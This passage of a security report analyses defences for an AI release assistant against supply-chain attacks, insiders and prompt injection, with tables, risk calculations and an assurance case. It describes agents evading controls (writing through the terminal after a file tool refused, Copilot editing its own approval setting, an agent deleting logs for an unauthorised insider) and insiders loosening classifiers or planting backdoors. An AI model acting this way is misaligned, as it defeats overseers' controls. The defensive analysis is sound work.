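| Scan or trial run | Prevents it if the malicious behaviour is visible | A disguise, or a trigger that the trial doesn't activate |
| Sandbox without credentials and with restricted traffic | Limits the damage, because there is no token to steal | A flaw in the sandbox, or a token that someone left inside it |
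| Separate, clean build for each release | Limits the damage to the test machine | Use of the same library in the build |
| Inventory and build logs | Help recovery by showing which runs used the bad version | Missing or altered records |
| Protected backups | Help recovery by providing clean copies | An attacker who can change the backups |

A patient thief could get past all the preventive controls in the table by changing the library's source, letting the normal build sign it, and keeping the code inactive until it detects a release build. The sandbox and the separate build would still limit the damage, however long the code stayed inactive. A team with little time should therefore probably start with isolation, then add a lockfile, which is easy to set up and stops unplanned updates.

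Isolation doesn't make the test results trustworthy, because the library runs the tests and could report that a harmful patch had passed. To check important safety limits, the team can run a few tests in a separate environment that doesn't use the library.

Once someone reports the malicious version, the team can use its inventory and logs to find the affected runs. It should revoke every token those runs could reach, rebuild any releases made with the library and warn users who installed them. It should also restore the assistant's skills, rule files and memory from copies that neither the assistant nor its test machine could write to. Matsuoka warns that an ordinary rollback can restore a hidden change if the attacker also altered the backups.

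## What can an insider do that the agent's defences cannot stop?

The people who run the release assistant can change its backups, and almost everything else that protects it, as part of their jobs. An insider who wants to publish a harmful release may only need to edit a setting they already control, without deceiving the model or hiding code in a package.

### Four cases that can look the same in a log

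Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, reviewed 198 papers that propose attacks on LLM-based systems or defences for them. They list 11 attack strategies, including the use of an insider, whom they define as an employee or partner with special privileges or knowledge concerning the training data, source code, infrastructure, model or retrieved documents. They list motives ranging from retaliation to money, and also include incompetence. They treat the theft of staff credentials as a separate strategy.

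A new address on the firewall's list could come from any of four sources, which need different responses:

- A malicious employee or contractor has real access and knows the team's habits. They can choose a quiet moment, give a plausible reason and answer questions about it.
- An outsider with a stolen staff account has the same permissions but usually knows less. A phone call to the account's owner may expose them.
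- A careless administrator makes a harmful change by mistake and has no reason to hide it. Automatic checks and an easy way to undo changes work well here.
- An agent can misuse the access the team gave it, although no person intends any harm.

Some insiders act only because someone has threatened them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, considers the coercion of employees as one form of attack. Requiring two people for a sensitive action helps protect these employees, because threatening one person is no longer enough to carry out the action.

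The Frontier Model Forum notes that agents working inside an organisation can pose insider threats. Like an employee, such an agent holds credentials and makes decisions, and a log may record its actions under the name of the person it works for. The Forum suggests granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them immediately afterwards, although this is inconvenient for recurring tasks such as a daily calendar update. It also warns that monitoring designed for actions people start may not be enough for agents that run long tasks through several sub-agents. A team can at least give each agent its own identity so investigators can tell its actions from those of staff.

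### What each role can read or change

The table lists typical roles in an organisation that runs agents. In a small team, one person may hold several of them.

| Role | Can read or change | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineer | System prompt, skills, tool descriptions | Tell the assistant to skip its checks for one contributor's patches |
| Platform administrator | Permission rules, firewall list, credentials | Open a route out, or copy the publishing credential |
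| Security engineer | Classifier thresholds, exemptions, alerts | Loosen a threshold until a particular attack gets through |
| Release maintainer | Approval queue | Approve an accomplice's harmful release |
| Log administrator | Records of prompts, tool calls and approvals | Read secrets in the records, or delete evidence |
| Data curator | Retrieved documents and stored memory | Plant a false rule for the assistant to find later |
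| Machine-learning engineer | Fine-tuning data and model weights | Add a backdoor, or copy the weights |

In the release assistant's case, the machine-learning engineer works for the model's vendor, because the release team never holds the weights. Staff who run the vendor's computers may also be able to do harm. Moia and colleagues point out that insiders with physical access to cloud infrastructure can attempt side-channel attacks, for example by measuring timing or power use.

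Many of these powers exist for good reasons. Legitimate scientific work can resemble misuse, so Anthropic lets vetted organisations obtain exemptions from certain classifier actions. Whoever grants these exemptions could give one to an accomplice, and the classifier would still be working as designed.

An insider may need only read access to help an attacker. Someone who can read the private log of which layer blocked each bug report could pass that feedback to an attacker outside without interacting with the assistant.

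Moia and colleagues also map 47 defensive techniques to the attack strategies each one weakens. In their mapping, validating and cleaning a model's inputs and outputs reduces attacks through prompts, but not attacks by insiders. The release assistant's input classifier, for example, checks bug reports, so it would not detect an insider changing its threshold.

### Why a control cannot stop the person who sets it

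Suppose a rule requires the publishing service to reject any release without a maintainer's approval. Someone has to be able to change this rule, because maintainers leave and procedures improve. If that person deletes it, the service will accept the next release without approval. The service has no basis for keeping the old rule, since both versions came from someone with the authority to set them.

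The team could add a second control over changes to the first, but then somebody can change the second. However many controls the team adds, it eventually has to either trust one person or require at least two people to make a change.

To find out which of these it has, the team can list every route to a particular harm and count the people whose combined authority each route requires. The number of insiders needed to cause the harm is the smallest of these counts:

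k = min(k₁, k₂, …, kₙ)

where kᵢ is the number of people needed for route i. Suppose the release team requires two maintainers to approve every publication.

| Route to a harmful release | People needed |
|---|---|
| Two maintainers approve it | 2 |
| An administrator creates two maintainer accounts and approves it with both | 1 |
| An administrator sets the number of required approvals to zero | 1 |
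| An administrator copies the publishing credential and uploads the package directly | 1 |
| A maintainer uses an emergency procedure that skips approval | 1 |

Here k is 1, so the two-maintainer rule does not stop a malicious administrator. GitHub's Copilot had a similar flaw when it could edit the setting that turned off its own approvals. To raise k to 2, the team must require two people for changes to accounts and approval rules, keep the credential where no single person can copy it, and restrict the emergency procedure.

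### Why an insider's requests look like ordinary work

A harmful change may be identical to a useful one. A security engineer who loosens the input classifier's threshold can say that the classifier blocks too many genuine bug reports, which may well be true. The engineer also uses the normal tools during normal hours.

Automatic detection produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose staff make 20,000 sensitive changes a year, two of them malicious, and a detector catches 90% of malicious changes but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It will raise about 200 false alarms a year and, on average, 1.8 real ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. These numbers are invented, but any detector for rare events has this problem. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms soon start dismissing them.

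Decoys produce fewer false alarms because nobody has an ordinary reason to use them. In its record of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a plan to install fake model weights that would reveal unauthorised access. The release team could leave a fake publishing credential among its secrets and investigate any attempt to use it. Decoys work less well against the people who installed them, and they can't detect an insider who uses only the access their job requires.

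An insider can also divide an attack into steps that each look reasonable. They might loosen the threshold in March, add a permitted address in May and have an accomplice file a bug report in June. A reviewer who examines each change separately could approve all of them. If someone compares the whole configuration with an approved baseline every few months, the first two changes will appear together.

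### The unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt

The clearest public example involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began adding comments about "white genocide" in South Africa to its answers to unrelated questions on the social network X.

VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

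xAI said that the prompt change had circumvented its existing code review process, but did not explain how. A reviewer may have approved the change without reading it, an account may have had permission to skip review, or someone may have edited the live prompt directly. Each would need a different fix. When users asked, Grok answered that a rogue employee was responsible, but a chatbot's answer is not evidence of what happened inside the company. VentureBeat reports that xAI did not name anyone, and the motive remains unknown.

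xAI announced three changes.

| Change | How it could help | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub | Outsiders can spot a bad instruction | A live prompt that differs from the published one |
| Add checks so that employees can't change the prompt without review | One person can no longer act alone | A reviewer who colludes or doesn't read the change |
| Have a team monitor Grok's answers at all hours | A bad prompt stays in use for less time | An instruction that rarely affects the answers |

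As in the LiteLLM attack, the public copy on GitHub could be clean even if the live prompt has been compromised. A stronger measure would be to have the service load a prompt only if its hash matches that of the version reviewers approved. The people who edit prompts must not be able to turn off this check.

xAI also reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. If both explanations are correct, whatever xAI did after the first incident was not enough to prevent the second.

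Users noticed the May change quickly because it affected answers about unrelated subjects. An instruction that applied to only one topic or one user might have stayed in place much longer. In an agent with tools, it could also have affected the agent's actions. By adding one sentence, an insider could instruct the release assistant to leave one contributor's changes out of the summaries that maintainers read.

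### How little evidence there is about agents

The Grok case is one incident, known mainly from the company's own account. It shows that a change to a system prompt can get past review, but not how often this happens or which controls would have stopped it.

Research on agents does not fill the gap. Moia and colleagues classify threats and estimate their severity but don't measure how often insiders attack. Chu excluded most vendor advisories, red-team reports and security conference talks, where an insider incident might appear. Companies also have reasons to keep such incidents private. The experiments on combined defences did not include insiders.

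A team can collect some evidence of its own by simulating insider attacks, which were part of Anthropic's plans from October 2024. The release team could give a trusted tester an ordinary administrator's account and ask them to publish a harmless, clearly marked package without anyone's help. If the tester succeeds, the team has found a route that needs only one person. The team learns less from a failure, because a real insider might have more time and know the system better.

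### Which insiders Anthropic's safeguards cover

In its May 2025 report, Anthropic describes AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that includes measures against the theft of model weights. Those measures are meant to stop "basic insiders", but not "sophisticated insiders" or state-compromised insiders.

Anthropic distinguishes basic from sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill. A basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access, so a new engineer who can make such a request counts as sophisticated. Anthropic's list of attackers in scope includes "internal employees", but these definitions appear only in a footnote, so someone who reads only the list would overestimate the coverage.

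Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's record of policy changes, the earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Insiders outside the scope of Anthropic's standard still face controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. Because the standard excludes people who can make such requests, Anthropic does not claim that these controls meet it against them.

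Anthropic excludes the state programmes that specifically target it because it expects testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This argument is weaker for an insider acting alone, who could publish the weights for anyone to use. It is also unclear whether staff at other companies, such as cloud providers, count as "internal employees", although Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security, including protection against insider threats.

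Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a much higher goal for the industry. The goal applies to AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. Developers of such AI should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access would not gain a significant ability to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on everyone, including the chief executive. It also notes that internal tools may have fewer restrictions than public products, and that insiders may modify the models.

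This is a recommendation, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic itself plans to collect central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including concerning behaviour by people and AI systems. The logs may help investigators catch an insider, but they don't prevent a harmful action. The insiders with the most access might also be able to alter the logs or the AI that searches them.

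The same policy says that security at this stage would probably need to roughly match RAND's Security Level 4. RAND, a US research institute, defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each based on the attackers it should be able to stop.

| RAND level | Attackers that it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
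| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state organisations |
| 5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

RAND's Level 3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 are different standards despite their similar names. RAND's recommendations include keeping the weights in a few closely monitored places, giving fewer people access and running an insider-threat programme. A team that only rents access to a model can apply the same ideas to its publishing credential. But the RAND levels concern stolen weights, so a high level doesn't show that an insider couldn't change a system prompt.

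### How well does two-person approval work?

Two-person approval is the most direct way to stop an insider from acting alone. It can fail if the second person is an accomplice or doesn't look carefully.

Suppose ten people can approve a release and two of them are working together. One of the two submits a harmful release, and the system picks a reviewer at random from the other nine. The chance of drawing the accomplice is 1/9, or about 11%. If honest reviewers miss 30% of harmful changes, the chance of approval is

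1/9 + (8/9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.38, or 38%

Careless reviewing accounts for about 27 of those 38 percentage points, more than twice as much as collusion. Both rates are assumptions, but they show why a team worried about collusion should also check whether its reviewers read what they approve.

An insider who can choose the reviewer will pick an accomplice, or the least careful colleague if they have no accomplice, so the system should assign the reviewer. It should also send a resubmitted request to the reviewer who rejected it, or show the rejection to the next reviewer, so that the insider can't keep submitting it until somebody approves.

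Separation of duties gives different steps to different people. For example, the person who writes the system prompt should not be able to deploy it, and the assistant's administrators should not manage its logs. Anthropic planned several clearance levels, separate permissions for each role and barriers between different kinds of sensitive material. A project with three maintainers can't fill that many roles, but it can ask someone at a partner project to hold the logs.

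### Short-lived access and limits on outgoing data

Short-lived access shortens the time a stolen credential works. If an administrator needs special access for one hour twice a week, that access is active about 1.2% of the time. A thief who obtains an old credential will probably find it has expired. But malicious software on the administrator's computer can wait for the next active hour, and a malicious administrator can simply request access. Short-lived access therefore helps more against outsiders than insiders, unless someone else checks each request.

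Anthropic also limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Weights are very large, so copying them at a restricted speed takes a long time and gives monitors more chance to notice. At one megabyte per second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to copy. A 20-kilobyte system prompt or a publishing credential would take a fraction of a second, so the limit offers the release team little protection.

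### Logs that administrators cannot quietly alter

A tamper-evident log lets investigators see whether someone has changed an old entry. One common design connects the entries with hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. If eᵢ is an entry and H is the hash function, each entry gets the fingerprint

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

which depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it. Changing the third entry changes the third fingerprint and all the later ones.

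An administrator who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. The system therefore has to send the newest fingerprint regularly to a place the administrator does not control, such as another organisation's server, so that investigators can compare the two records. The administrator can still delete or change entries made since the system last sent a fingerprint, so it should send them often.

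A log can mislead even if nobody has altered it. If a thief approved a release from a maintainer's account, the log will show the maintainer as the approver. If an administrator switched off logging first, the harmful action won't appear, so a gap in the log should raise an alarm. Somebody also has to read the log, and it should not be the person whose actions it records.

### Independent review

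Reviewers are more likely to be frank if their income and careers don't depend on the people they review. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, external reviewers of its risk reports may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. The policy requires external review when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information. Anthropic also plans to commission a roughly annual check on whether it has followed its main procedures, but the check does not assess how well they work.

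Staff may notice things that no reviewer would. Anthropic's policy lets them report suspected violations anonymously. At least one board member must receive any report about the officer responsible for the policy. A smaller team could name someone outside the project to receive such reports.

An outside reviewer should collect the release assistant's live configuration directly from the systems. If an administrator prepares the evidence, the reviewer may be checking an edited copy.

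### Emergencies, costs and staff privacy

Sometimes the second person is asleep when the team needs to act, so most systems have an emergency procedure that bypasses normal approval. An insider can misuse it by inventing an emergency or causing one. The team can reduce this risk by limiting what one person can do under the procedure. A single maintainer might be able to stop the assistant, revoke credentials and block new releases, while publishing would still take two people. Every use of the procedure should alert the whole team and lead to a review soon afterwards. An insider could still interrupt the service, but that is easier to reverse than a malicious release that thousands of developers have installed.

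Temporary exceptions can also become permanent. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic says it is still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls, so even a company with a large security programme has not eliminated them.

These controls take a lot of staff time. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, and that its ASL-3 work had added more than 100 controls. The release team doesn't have the staff for anything similar. It could require two people only for actions that are hard to reverse or that weaken another control, such as publishing a release, adding a maintainer, changing approval rules or turning off logs. Ordinary patches could keep their normal review.

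Monitoring also affects honest employees. Logs of an agent's work can contain private messages, unfinished ideas and complaints about colleagues, and a manager could use the logs for purposes unrelated to security. People who know this may move their work to private accounts, where the team has no logs. The Frontier Model Forum says that keeping agents' behaviour visible without compromising users' privacy is an unsolved problem.

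The team can limit how far monitoring intrudes on staff privacy by keeping detailed records of changes to controls and uses of sensitive credentials, but much less about everyday conversations. It should tell staff what it records, delete the records after a fixed period and require two people to open anyone's private messages. Otherwise, the person who monitors insiders would have more access to private information than anyone else in the team, and nobody would check how they used it.

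## How should an engineer justify a layered defence that has these gaps?

The release team can't close every gap in its defences, so it needs to explain honestly why it uses the assistant anyway. It can do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably secure, with its claims, evidence and assumptions written out. In it, the team can record which attacks its defences should stop, why it believes they do, and who has accepted the remaining risks.

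### A short assurance case for the release assistant

The case begins with a claim narrow enough to test:

> Someone who can only write bug reports and comments cannot obtain the publishing credential or cause a release that no maintainer has approved.

The claim covers attackers who know the whole design, open new accounts and try as often as they like. It does not include a guarantee that maintainers will approve only good releases, because a false bug report could mislead them.

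The claim depends on these trusted components: the publishing service and the machine it runs on, the code that checks tool permissions, the sandbox, and the maintainers' accounts. An attacker who controls any of them may be able to make the claim false. The claim should hold even if the model obeys the attacker and the input classifier accepts everything, so neither is a trusted component.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes deterministic controls, such as a sandbox or a limit on tool access, from probabilistic ones, such as classifiers, and suggests that developers combine the two. In the release team's case, deterministic controls support the claim. Probabilistic controls are useful because they reduce the number of harmful patches that reach a maintainer, but that reduction is much harder to guarantee.

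| Layer | What the case needs from it | Evidence the team collects |
|---|---|---|
| Trained resistance | Fewer harmful patches for maintainers to catch | Results of an adaptive test on the whole stack |
| Input classifier | Fewer harmful patches for maintainers to catch | Misses in the same test; false alarms on past bug reports |
| Tool permissions | The assistant can request a release but not publish one | Attempts to make forbidden calls from the assistant's own account |
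| Sandbox with restricted outbound traffic | Test code cannot reach a credential or an unlisted address | A rehearsal with a harmless test package |
| Output or action checks | No patch changes the list of maintainers | Patches that deliberately break each rule |
| Human approval | The publishing service refuses any release without a valid approval | Requests with missing, expired or reused approvals; the share of planted faults that maintainers catch |

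The case also lists what the claim leaves out. Each of these risks needs an owner, and an event that makes the owner reconsider.

| Excluded risk | Owner | Event that reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer approves a harmful patch | Lead maintainer | Reviewers miss more than one in five planted faults |
| A malicious package runs in the publishing service or the assistant's own process | Head of infrastructure | A new package in either place, or a reported compromise of an existing one |
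| The model inserts vulnerabilities because of a backdoor | Lead maintainer | A new model version or vendor |
| An administrator misuses their access, alone or with others | Chair of the foundation that funds the project | Someone gains administrator access, or an insider exercise succeeds |

Whoever owns a risk needs the authority to pay for a fix or switch the assistant off. Administrators shouldn't own the risk of malicious administrators, since they would be accepting it on behalf of the people they could harm.

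The team should also reopen the whole case whenever it adds a tool, a skill or a permission, and at least every six months. The regular review matters even if the assistant hasn't changed, because attackers get better models.

### What one benchmark score cannot support

If the assistant's model has a 1% attack success rate on a public benchmark, that does not justify a manager's claim that "Our layered defence blocks 99% of attacks, so the release assistant is secure." The score may be accurate, but it probably comes from a fixed set of injections and different tools. The benchmark is unlikely to include a malicious test package or a dishonest administrator, so the score covers only one kind of attack. Even if the 1% rate held for the release assistant itself, it would give little protection against an attacker who can keep filing bug reports.

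The manager's claim is also hard to disprove, because "secure" doesn't specify an attacker or a type of harm. One unapproved release caused by a bug report would disprove the team's claim. David C similarly advises being wary of any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection and looking for vendors who understand how their product reduces it.

The team can still cite the score as evidence of the model's trained resistance, along with the benchmark's version, the number of test cases and the date. It should be careful with small samples, because an attack that works 14% of the time will still fail in 20 independent attempts out of 20 about 5% of the time. Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 failed attempts in a row. Neither calculation covers an attacker who finds a method the testers never tried.

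In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK warn that current evaluations can be sensitive to minor changes of meaning and only partly reflect real conditions. They write that the resulting gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

If they are right, an assurance case that relies mainly on the model's behaviour will be weak. Engineers can more easily validate a rule in ordinary code, such as one that makes the publishing service refuse unapproved releases.

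### A coverage matrix for the three classes of attack

The claim is about outsiders who write text. To plan for the other attackers too, the team can group its controls by whether they prevent an attack, limit its damage, detect it or help the team recover.

| | Architecture-specific attack | Supply-chain compromise | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Classifier that reads whole discussions; security settings outside the assistant's reach | Lockfile; delayed updates | Two people for publishing and for changes to approval rules |
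| Damage limitation | Narrow tool permissions; no publishing credential | Sandbox without credentials; separate build for each release | Access that expires; an emergency procedure that cannot publish |
| Detection | Alerts on blocked tool calls | Alerts on blocked connections | Decoy credential; logs that another organisation holds |
| Recovery | Reversal of patches; clean copies of memory and skills | Inventory; new tokens; rebuilt releases | Backups that no single person can alter; removal of the insider's access |

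The matrix can look more complete than it is, so the team should mark each control as tested, untested or only planned, and treat an untested control as a gap. It should also look for controls that depend on the same person or machine. If one administrator can change the sandbox, the alerts and the approval rules, that person could quickly weaken the controls in all three columns. The team can draw further entries from Chu's table of recommended defences and the risks they leave.

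Prevention usually gets the most attention, but the other rows matter most when the team has misjudged an attack. A clean backup that the attacker could not change is useful whether the damage came from a bug report, a package or a colleague.

### Measuring which layer stopped an attack

An overall attack success rate doesn't show which layer needs work. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, placed a recorder between each agent and its model to capture what the model received and what it tried to do. The attacker was another agent that could send tasks to the target but couldn't run commands on the target's machine. It tried to persuade the target to install a program that would give the attacker access to decoy secrets.

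Han tested three agent products with five models each, running three versions of the attack 20 times on every combination of product and model, for 900 runs in total.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began the attack, then stopped on its own | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model carried out the attack, but the agent's controls blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
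| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The 9.1% understates how effective the controls were, because in most runs the model had already stopped the attack. The model complied fully with the attack in 82 + 243 = 325 runs, and the controls blocked 82 of those, or 25%. An engineer needs this conditional rate to calculate how often both layers fail together.

Han explains that the controls didn't block more because, when one refused an action, the model often tried to achieve the same result another way. For example, after a file tool refused to write to a protected location, the model wrote there through the terminal. A control therefore has to cover every route to the same result.

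The products also differed greatly, although they used the same five models.

| Agent product | Model refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 69.3% | 12.0% |
| OpenClaw | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 45.0% |

Models refused less often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, but the attack succeeded about half as often in OpenClaw. A team that measured only refusals would have wrongly concluded that Claude Code was more resistant to the attack.

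Hermes labels messages from other agents as untrusted. When Han replaced the label with more neutral wording, for one model and one version of the attack, the success rate rose from 0% to 60%. Adding a label also cut the success rate from 95% to 0% for content from tools and from 35% to 0% for stored memories.

These are striking results for such a simple measure, but each rests on only 20 runs per condition. Han deliberately tested the message labels on a combination where the products had differed most, so the average effect is probably smaller. The attacks also weren't designed to defeat the labels, and adaptive attacks have beaten Spotlighting, a similar defence.

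Han adjusted the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes, so 27% is not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Classifying the runs also took some judgement. An AI judge classified each run twice and gave the same answer 89.6% of the time, and a person decided the runs where its answers differed.

The release team could use the same four outcomes in its own tests, but it would learn little from them about a malicious package, because a recorder between the agent and the model captures only indirect evidence of what happens without a call to the model.

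### A test for each class of attack

For architecture-specific attacks, the team needs an adaptive test of the whole stack. The team gives the testers the full design, the private log of which layer blocked each attempt, and a copy of the assistant connected to a fake package registry. It decides in advance how much time they get and what counts as a successful attack, such as an unapproved release. Afterwards it reports the number of attempts, the best attack and the four outcomes from Han's study.

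Repeating the best attacks with one layer switched off shows what that layer contributes. If the results barely change without the input classifier, the classifier adds little protection against attackers this capable. The six agencies also recommend testing agents at different levels of autonomy and with different tools, since an assistant that resists attacks when it can only read files may behave differently when it can run code.

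The test should also measure detection. David C expects that attackers will need to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. If the testers trigger 50 blocked calls and nobody on the team notices, the alerts don't work.

For supply-chain compromise, the team can rehearse a bad update:

1. A trusted engineer prepares a harmless package and adds it to the test environment from a private registry.
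2. When the package runs, it tries to read a decoy token, contact a server that the team owns and add a comment to the built release.
3. One person knows the schedule and can stop the exercise. Everyone else responds as they would to a real attack.
4. The team records how long it takes to raise an alarm, find every affected run, replace the tokens and rebuild the release.

The team should run this rehearsal twice, once among the test packages and once among the packages the assistant is built from. The second run will probably go worse, because those packages run outside the sandbox.

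The team should extend its insider exercise with a trusted administrator to include people with ordinary accounts. The six agencies describe a malicious insider who asks an agent, in one request, to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't authorised to delete them.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised. A tester with a contributor's account could therefore ask the release assistant for a normal bug fix together with something only maintainers may do. The assistant passes if it, or a service it calls, checks the contributor's rights as well as the assistant's. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

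An insider exercise can damage trust if staff think its purpose is to catch them out. Management should approve it in writing, use decoy data and treat the results as findings about the system.

### Estimating the expected loss

These tests show where the defences are weak, but not which weakness to fix first. One way to decide is to estimate the average loss per year from each class of attack and add up the results:

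L = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ × cᵢ

For class i, fᵢ is the number of attempts per year, pᵢ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and cᵢ is the average cost of a success. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the usual severity scores for software vulnerabilities are not enough for this purpose, because a weakness in one component of an agent can harm users through another. The cost of a compromised test library should therefore include the cost of any bad release it leads to.

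This example uses invented figures. The injection row includes injections designed around this particular stack.

| Class | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Cost of a success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 200 | 1% | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Compromised dependency | 0.2 | 50% | $800,000 | $80,000 |
| Insider | 0.05 | 50% | $2,000,000 | $50,000 |

The total is $170,000. The team is considering two improvements. One is a filter that halves the losses from injection. The other is better containment, meaning a stricter sandbox and a separate build, which cuts losses from injection and compromised dependencies by 60%. Insiders can turn the containment off, so it doesn't reduce the losses they cause.

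| Option | Injection | Dependency | Insider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $40,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $170,000 |
| Filter | $20,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Containment | $16,000 | $32,000 | $50,000 | $98,000 |
| Both | $8,000 | $32,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |

Using a filter to halve the success rate of injections lowers the total by only 12%, while containment lowers it by 42%. The filter saves $20,000 on its own but only $8,000 once containment is in place. Even the $8,000 depends on the filter working equally well on the attacks that containment doesn't stop, and the two may fail on the same attacks.

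After containment, insiders account for more than half of the remaining loss. A rule that halved the insider loss, such as requiring two people for any change to the sandbox, would save $25,000, about three times the additional saving from the filter. It would also protect the containment. If an administrator turned the containment off for three months of the year, its $72,000 saving would fall to about $54,000, even if the administrator meant no harm.

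### Does this give guesses a false precision?

The dollar figure is the product of three guesses, so it may be no more than a guess itself, especially for rare events. Suppose the team has run the assistant for two years without any sign of an attack through a dependency. If such attacks arrived at random 1.5 times a year on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of having none in two years. The team's record therefore can't rule out a rate more than seven times the 0.2 in the table, even if the team would have noticed every attempt.

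A calculation with ranges better reflects how uncertain the estimates are. In the table below, the estimate for injection could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and the estimates for the rarer attacks by a factor of ten.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Dependency | $8,000 | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Insider | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
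| Total | $33,000 | $170,000 | $1,380,000 |
| Saving from the filter | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Saving from containment | $16,800 | $72,000 | $528,000 |

The highest total is about 42 times the lowest, so a report that gives the $170,000 figure should also give the range. The three classes are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but that doesn't make the central figure reliable.

The comparison between the two options is much more reliable. If I is the loss from injection and D the loss from dependencies, containment saves 0.6 × (I + D) and the filter saves 0.5 × I. Containment therefore saves more whatever I and D are, provided the 60% and 50% are about right. The team can test those two percentages more easily than it can estimate how often insiders attack.

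Costs can change the decision. Suppose containment costs $60,000 a year. With injection at its central estimate, the saving exceeds the cost only if

0.6 × ($40,000 + D) > $60,000

which means that D must be above $60,000. Each attempted dependency attack costs $400,000 on average (a 50% chance of losing $800,000), so containment pays for itself if such attempts happen more often than about once every seven years. The team still has to guess, but it only has to decide whether the true frequency is above or below that level.

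The team also needs a worst-case limit that doesn't depend on frequency, because an insider attack that costs $2 million might end the project even though its expected loss is only $50,000 a year. If 100 computers a minute install the newest version of the library, and the team can withdraw a bad release within an hour of publication, at most about 6,000 installations are exposed. If the rehearsal shows that detection and withdrawal take four hours, the number rises to about 24,000. The risk owner can decide whether that exposure is tolerable without knowing how likely the attack is.

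### What official and industry guidance adds

The six agencies take the strictest position, recommending that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. Drafting a patch for review may be a low-risk task, but publishing a library that thousands of developers install is not. The agencies also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself. The release team's separate publishing service is one such control.

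The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, published interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models acted without permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. It also asked them to name a person responsible for each agent's operation and to have a way to halt the agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. The NCSC was still preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

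The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, puts more weight on usefulness. It suggests limits on what an agent can reach but asks deployers to balance security against usability. It also divides responsibility among model developers, tool providers, deployers and users, which helps with the assurance case because the release team can't fix the model's training and the vendor can't fix the team's approval rules.

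NIST, the US standards institute, and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, provide more general material. The Forum considers NIST's security frameworks still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent, but says such frameworks were not designed for the new problems that agents create. The six agencies recommend NIST's zero-trust guidance, under which a system checks every request, even those from inside the network. They suggest OWASP's material for threat modelling, but warn that its 2025 list for LLM applications may miss attacks unique to agents. OWASP has a separate list for agentic applications.

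| Guidance | Most useful for | What the team still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Six agencies, including the NCSC | Limits on which tasks to delegate; risk owners; incident exercises | Decide which tasks are low-risk |
| NCSC interim advice | Containment and a way to halt the agent | Test that the halt works |
| Frontier Model Forum | Division of responsibility between companies | Decide how much usability to give up |
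| NIST frameworks | Identity, access and infrastructure | Adapt them to agents |
| OWASP lists | A starting point for threat modelling | Add attacks on its own architecture |

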